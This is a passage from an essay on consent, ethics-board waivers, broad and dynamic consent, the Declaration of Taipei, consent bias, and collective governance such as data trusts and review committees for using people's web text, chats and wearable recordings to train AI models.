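Minimal risk means that harm is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In a 2008 letter to HHS, the US health department, its advisory committee on research protections recommended using the average person's life as the benchmark. Training probably adds very little to the everyday risk of most people in a web corpus, but it could add a lot for those whose passports and social security numbers turned up in CommonPool. A board should therefore reject an unfiltered crawl, but it could approve a filtered one if the developer showed how much personal detail the filters miss and how much the model can reproduce. For the headband maker, the risk depends more on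 how it plans to use customers' recordings. Using them to improve sleep reports on its own servers is probably minimal risk, but searching them for signs of depression is not.

The committee interpreted practicability strictly, requiring that the research itself be impracticable without the waiver, not just that asking for consent would be difficult. Cost, convenience and speed are not sufficient reasons by themselves. Better reasons include a sample that would become badly biased, people who have moved or died, and the danger of reattaching names to coded records just to contact the people they describe. Researchers should also be able to explain why they cannot work with people who can consent.

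A developer that trains on web text can meet part of this test, since it cannot contact most of the people in its corpus. It is less clear whether it could build the model from other text. In 2025 a group led by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Models that the group trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, which were then about two years old. So a developer can train a useful model without copying everything it can reach, though perhaps not one of the best. Open licences do not settle the privacy question, because a page's author cannot consent for the people the page describes.

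The committee also judged practicability against the aims that researchers state in their protocol. A developer whose stated aim was to build the most capable model possible could nearly always claim to need more data. The board would then have to decide, with no guidance from the criteria, whether that aim justified using people's data without asking them.

The headband maker fails this test for anyone who still opens its app. It might pass for former customers who have changed their email addresses, or for a study of a disease so rare that losing a few recordings would ruin the study.

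Neither developer needs all of its data in identifiable form. A language model has to learn who the president of France is, but not a private person's phone number. The EDPB suggests that scrapers exclude whole websites whose structure means they contain certain kinds of data, and filter out details that follow a recognisable pattern. The headband maker can remove names and addresses before training, as Interaxon did. An American board might then have no say, because the Common Rule would probably no longer cover the recordings.

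The committee advised boards to judge the effect on people's rights by checking whether another law entitles those people to be asked. It gave the example of a researcher who wants 20 years of students' grades with identifiers. Federal education law generally requires the students' written permission, so a waiver would violate their rights. Article 9 of the GDPR gives Marta a similar right over her recordings, as Washington State's health data act does for a customer there.

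Boards should also consider whether people would object if they knew. The answer may depend on who uses the data and why. In a study published in 2019, Gesine Richter and colleagues surveyed about 500 outpatients at a German university hospital, and roughly three-quarters accepted medical research on their records without consent. But in 2021, when the English health service planned to collect family doctors' records unless patients opted out, more than a million people opted out in one month, and the government put the plan on hold. Many who opted out worried that companies would get the data.

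A study must meet all five criteria, so the headband archive fails for current customers. A web corpus could pass, but only with serious filtering, published sources and a way for people to object. A European developer that relies on legitimate interest instead doesn't need a board's approval, but it must document its own assessment before it starts, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026).

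Consent waivers now also cover more kinds of research. The committee noted in 2008 that the Food and Drug Administration had no matching waiver criteria for the studies it regulates. A rule in the Federal Register (2023) now allows waivers for certain minimal-risk clinical investigations, which could matter to a headband maker that wants to sell its product as a medical device.

### Consent to a field of research

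Broad consent falls between consent to one study and no consent. People agree to future research of a described kind before anyone has planned the particular studies. Section 46.116(d) of the Common Rule allows broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable information, including information first collected for a purpose other than research. HHS explains that the rule created two exemptions to go with broad consent, one for storing such data and one for using them.

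Researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. They must say what information they might use, whether they might share it, what kinds of institution might receive it and for how long, which can be indefinitely. Unless researchers plan to tell people about each study, they must also warn them that the research might include studies they would have refused. If Marta gave broad consent to "research on sleep and its disorders", it would cover building a better sleep-staging model and probably a study of insomnia and depression, but not building an assistant that writes computer code.

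The American rule also protects people who refuse broad consent, because a board cannot later waive consent for storing or reusing their identifiable data. AI companies should likewise not seek another legal basis for training on a user's chats after she has switched training off. But the American rule gives institutions a reason not to ask for consent. A university that asks 10,000 patients must record and respect every refusal, while one that never asks can still apply for a waiver or remove the identifiers.

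European law allows something similar. Under Recital 33 of the GDPR, part of its preamble, people may consent to certain areas of research, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on research, "scientific research" alone is too vague, but cancer research or research in criminology would be specific enough. A project may take an unexpected direction as long as it stays within the area and what people could reasonably expect.

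The EDPB wants researchers to compensate for the vaguer purpose by publishing details of each project as it begins, so that people can decide whether to withdraw. It also wants them to consider letting consent expire. In one of its hypothetical examples, a network of university hospitals collects data from patients' treatment for five years, then has to ask for consent again before adding new data. An ethics committee reviews each project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the projects.

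A company could not use this approach for ordinary commercial training, which would probably not count as research. What counts as research may change, however. Wyber notes that a definition of research in the GDPR could also influence European copyright law, which relies on the concept without defining it. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, asks legislators to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation. That would help prevent product development from counting as research just because it is innovative.

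### Choices that people can revise

Dynamic consent lets people revisit their choices, usually through a website or app. In the EDPB's version, researchers ask for consent to each new project once they know what the project is. If Marta had joined her phone study on those terms, her university would have asked for her consent to the depression model, and she could have refused while still supporting the original research. A research team can run such a system for years. CHRIS, a health study in the Italian Alps, has used dynamic consent since 2011 and enrolled more than 13,000 adults.

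People may not use the control that dynamic consent gives them. Lee and Lee (2021), in *Dynamic Consent for Sensor-Driven Research*, gave 23 South Korean students a fitness tracker, a heart-rate monitor and an app that recorded data from their phones for four weeks. The students could switch off any type of data at any time, and a survey reminded them of this every evening. Almost none of them changed anything, and apart from technical problems, they switched off only Bluetooth, the mood surveys, physical activity and the tracker, because of exams or low batteries.

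In interviews with 17 of the students, the most common reason for leaving sensors on was the effort of switching them off. One student wanted to switch off location tracking in a hurry, could not find it in the long list and gave up. Another sometimes wanted to switch it off but worried about harming the research and losing pay, although the researchers had said there was no penalty. Some thought they had already agreed to everything by signing up. Others trusted the researchers because students could switch the sensors off.

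At least two of the students wanted to use a control and didn't, so the finding does not show that the students had no need for the controls. With only 23 students and no comparison group, the study also cannot show how much a better design would help. Lee and Lee suggest grouping the sensors into categories and letting people set rules in advance, such as stopping heart-rate tracking whenever they get home. The maker of Marta's headband could ask her one question for each new field of research and leave a recording out of training if she doesn't answer.

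### The Declaration of Taipei

The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted the Declaration of Taipei in 2002 to complement the Declaration of Helsinki, and revised it in 2016. It sets rules for doctors on identifiable data in health databases and biobanks (stores of biological samples), whether or not anyone uses the data for research. According to the WMA's *Declaration of Taipei* page, the declaration's drafters concluded that the main risks might come from commercial, administrative or political uses.

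The Declaration (WMA 2016) accepts consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" only if people are told the database's purpose and risks, who can get access, how it protects privacy, who governs it and whether anyone may use it commercially. They must also be told that they may be unable to withdraw once someone has made their data non-identifiable. Under this rule, Marta's university could not have waited until she tried to withdraw to tell her that.

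An independent ethics committee must approve both the database and the use of its data, check whether the original consent is sufficient, and have the right to monitor what happens afterwards. The people in charge of the database must also plan for a change of owner. Most of the brain data companies that *Science* reviewed would fall short of this requirement.

The Declaration is much stricter about waivers than the Common Rule. It allows a waiver only to protect the population's health from a clearly identified, serious and immediate threat, and only when anonymous data would not be enough. A study of a dangerous epidemic might qualify, but training a better sleep model would not. It also accepts other procedures if a democratically adopted national law authorises them and strict data protection rules apply. This exception is sensible because many useful studies of old hospital records involve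 no emergency, and the researchers could not reach every patient.

The Declaration addresses doctors and only encourages others to follow it, so a headband company can ignore it. Its influence may be growing, since Espí (2025) points out in *Ethics in Data-driven Research* that the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki refers to it for the first time. The WMA began revising it in April 2025. The WMA's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026) reports that experts at a June 2026 meeting discussed the absence of marginalised groups from research and how to share its benefits fairly. The revision would be a good opportunity to say whether a model trained on a database falls under the database's rules.

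### Too many requests, and the wrong sample

Several critics argue that consent fails even when companies ask honestly, partly because people receive too many requests. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an average American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. If every developer that holds Marta's data wrote to her before each training run, she would soon stop reading the messages, and her agreement would mean as little as a click on a cookie banner. This is a strong reason to ask rarely and about things that matter, such as brain recordings, but it doesn't justify leaving out the headband maker's one question.

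Another reason is that asking can leave a biased sample. Suppose a wearable company has a million customers, of whom 800,000 belong to a larger group and 200,000 to a smaller one. If 60% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group consent, the company gets 480,000 and 60,000 people's data. The smaller group's share of the training data is then

60,000 / (480,000 + 60,000) ≈ 11.1%

instead of 20%. A model trained on these data might work less well for the smaller group, whose members may have had good historical reasons to distrust the request.

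In 2004, Jack Tu and colleagues reported that nurses for a Canadian stroke registry obtained consent from only 39% of eligible patients in one phase and 51% in the next. About 7% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with about 22% of those who did not enrol. Many patients were too ill to be asked or died first, so a registry limited to those who consented would have made strokes look far less deadly. Tu and colleagues concluded that the law should permit waivers of consent for low-risk studies of this kind.

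The bias is not always so large or predictable. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of medical records covering about 160,000 patients, roughly two-thirds of whom had consented. Those who consented often differed from the others in age, sex, income or health, but the differences did not follow a consistent pattern. A developer therefore has to measure whether asking for consent spoils its data rather than assume that it does.

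It can also correct some of the damage. In the example, the company could give each record from the smaller group twice the weight of a record from the larger one, use only 240,000 of the larger group's records, or recruit 60,000 more volunteers from the smaller group. Any of these would restore the 20% share. None would help if the people who refused differed in a way the company could not see, for example if the most depressed customers were the least likely to reply. In the stroke registry, the outcome the researchers were studying also determined who could consent, so weighting could not fully correct the bias. A headband maker would rarely face a problem this severe.

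### Inferences about people who refused

In 2014, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum identified a more fundamental problem, which they called the tyranny of the minority. When a few people reveal something about themselves, a company can learn to infer it about everyone who resembles them, even if those people never reveal it. Friends tend to have things in common, so in a 2010 study of Facebook users, Alan Mislove and colleagues could infer some characteristics accurately when as few as 20% of users had disclosed them.

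Suppose a fifth of headband owners let the maker use their recordings to train a model that recognises depression, and Marta refuses. The maker leaves her recordings out of the training data, but the finished model can still assess her the next time she wears the headband. An insurer might also use the model to assess her from other data about her sleep. Her refusal made little difference because it only kept her recordings out of training and did not limit what anyone could use the model to find out about her.

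This argument shows that consent to training is not enough, but it does not show that companies may stop asking for it. Marta still had an interest in keeping her recordings from people she had not chosen to trust. In Europe, the maker would also need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to analyse her new recordings, so she would have another chance to refuse. Companies should ask for consent to training and assessment separately, and should never treat agreement to one as agreement to the other. When an insurer makes the assessment a condition of cover, asking for Marta's consent protects her very little, and only a limit on the use itself would help.

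Courts have occasionally recognised that one person's data can also concern someone else. In 2003 Iceland's Supreme Court allowed a woman to keep her dead father's medical records out of a planned national health database because they might reveal information about her. That reasoning works for close relatives but would be unworkable for a model trained on millions of strangers, any of whom might resemble any other, so protection for such groups has to come from collective decisions.

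### Committees, trusts and communities

The most common collective arrangement is a data access committee, which decides who may use a dataset and for what. The NIH has run such committees for its genetic database, dbGaP, since 2007. They check whether each request fits what the participants agreed to. Dina Paltoo and colleagues reported in 2014 that 2,221 researchers had gained access to 304 studies and produced 924 publications. This is good evidence that committees can control access without stopping research. It is weaker evidence that they protect participants, since few participants would know if someone misused their data, and NIH employees rather than participants sit on these committees.

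Approving a project also does not ensure that its data will be used as approved. UK Biobank approved the hospital project from which a postgraduate later took participants' records to sell. A committee overseeing AI training would need technical controls, such as a secure environment that developers cannot download data from, and regular audits of what developers did with the models.

A data trust goes further by giving trustees a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose data they manage. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed letting people choose among several trusts with different policies. One might share sleep recordings only with hospitals, while another might license them to companies and pay its members. A trust could bargain with Marta's headband maker on behalf of 100,000 owners, which no single owner could do. It would also spare owners most of the requests.

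Data trusts have been hard to put into practice. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed one in 2018 for data from a planned district in Toronto, but critics objected that a company should not design the body meant to restrain it. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in 2020, before the trust existed. A trust can also protect only data that it can withhold. It could refuse to hand over its members' brain recordings, but it could not stop a crawler from copying their forum posts.

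Communities can also govern data about themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted to build speech recognition for the Māori language. According to Karen Hao's 2022 account in *MIT Technology Review*, about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days. The contributors knew who wanted their voices and why, and their community got a working tool. Te Hiku shares the recordings under a licence that requires projects to respect Māori values and pass any benefits back to the Māori people, and it did not give them to large technology companies.

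This is an encouraging record for a small group with a shared language and an institution its members already trusted. Headband owners have neither, and they have no obvious representative. The arrangement also did not bind outsiders. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours in Māori, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked its community.

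Without such representation, individual consent can miss what a group cares about. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that the project concerned diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The consent form had mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", so the university could argue that some of the later research was permitted. The university settled in 2010, paid a total of $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining samples. A tribal representative on a review committee could have predicted the objection.

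Benefit sharing responds to a different complaint, that people bear the risks while a company keeps the gains. The Declaration of Taipei calls for it, especially for vulnerable communities, and Hanley and colleagues make the same call for brain data. But a company should not be able to override a refusal by offering benefits, so it should provide them in addition to obtaining consent or independent review.

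### When review becomes a formality

If a committee can approve training without consent, a company might set up a friendly one and present its approval as evidence that the training is ethical. Even boards that follow official rules may be unreliable. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office made up a company and a surgical gel, then asked three private ethics boards to approve a trial of the gel on people. Two refused, but the third, Coast IRB, approved the trial.

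Companies paid Coast to review their studies, and a board that rejects too many may lose customers. A committee inside an AI company would face more pressure to approve studies, because its members might owe their jobs to the executives whose projects they judge. Facebook's research panel, which had no outside members, was an early example of this arrangement, which is best avoided.

An AI company could write parts of the Common Rule into its committee's charter. The rule requires a review board to have at least five members, including one with no other connection to the institution, and nobody may review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an institution's officials can overrule the board's approval of a study but not its rejection. The board can also suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious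 harm.

Other review board rules would not transfer well to companies. A single reviewer may approve a low-risk study, but only the full board may reject one. This saves time in a university, but it would make approval too easy in a company that chose the reviewer. Boards must also keep minutes that record votes and the reasons for rejecting or changing a study, and federal officials can inspect those minutes. A private committee has no such inspector, so it should publish its decisions instead. Even the oversight body that the EDPB suggests for broad consent would only give opinions on new projects, whereas the Declaration of Taipei requires a committee's approval.

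A company that holds millions of people's recordings would need more than one outsider on its committee. A more credible committee would have a majority of outsiders, some chosen by users or patient groups, with fixed terms and funding that the company could not cut after an unwelcome decision. Meta similarly funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts, through a trust that the company cannot revoke. Confidentiality agreements and deadlines can address much of companies' concern that outsiders might leak secrets and delay products, as they already do in drug trials.

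Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether the committee had any effect. Publishing how many proposals it changed, what it required and what its audits found would be more informative than publishing its approval rate, since a good committee may also approve most proposals after persuading developers to fix them. A regulator should also be able to overrule the committee, because even an independent committee can come to share the outlook of the developers it meets every month.

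### Safeguards for each kind of data

No committee can read a whole web crawl. A headband maker can email its users to ask for consent, so it does not need a committee to waive that step. The workable safeguards, and the bodies that could enforce them, therefore differ between scraped data and data a company collects from its own users.

| Data route | Workable safeguards | Who would enforce them |
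|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Exclusion of sites that hold mostly private data, filters with published error rates, a searchable list of pages, a right to object, and outside review of the whole collection process | Data protection regulators in the EU. In the US, mainly the FTC, if a company breaks its promises, so outside review would need a new law |
| Chats with an assistant | A free choice for each user, refusals that the company cannot override, and separate consent for health details | EU regulators, and the FTC when a company misleads users or quietly changes its terms |
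| Recordings of work | Volunteers only, a collective agreement on use, and staged tasks in place of real customers' records | Works councils and labour courts where they exist, and EU regulators. Elsewhere, mostly unions and employment contracts |
| Wearable recordings | Consent to a described field, a new question for each new field, and an independent committee for former customers' data and access to the model | EU regulators, the FTC, and customers themselves in Washington State. The committee could enforce its decisions only if it had a binding veto |
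| Old research datasets | A check of the original consent, fresh consent from people whom researchers can reach, and a waiver or access committee for the rest | Ethics boards and research funders, archives through their agreements with users, and EU regulators while the data remain personal |
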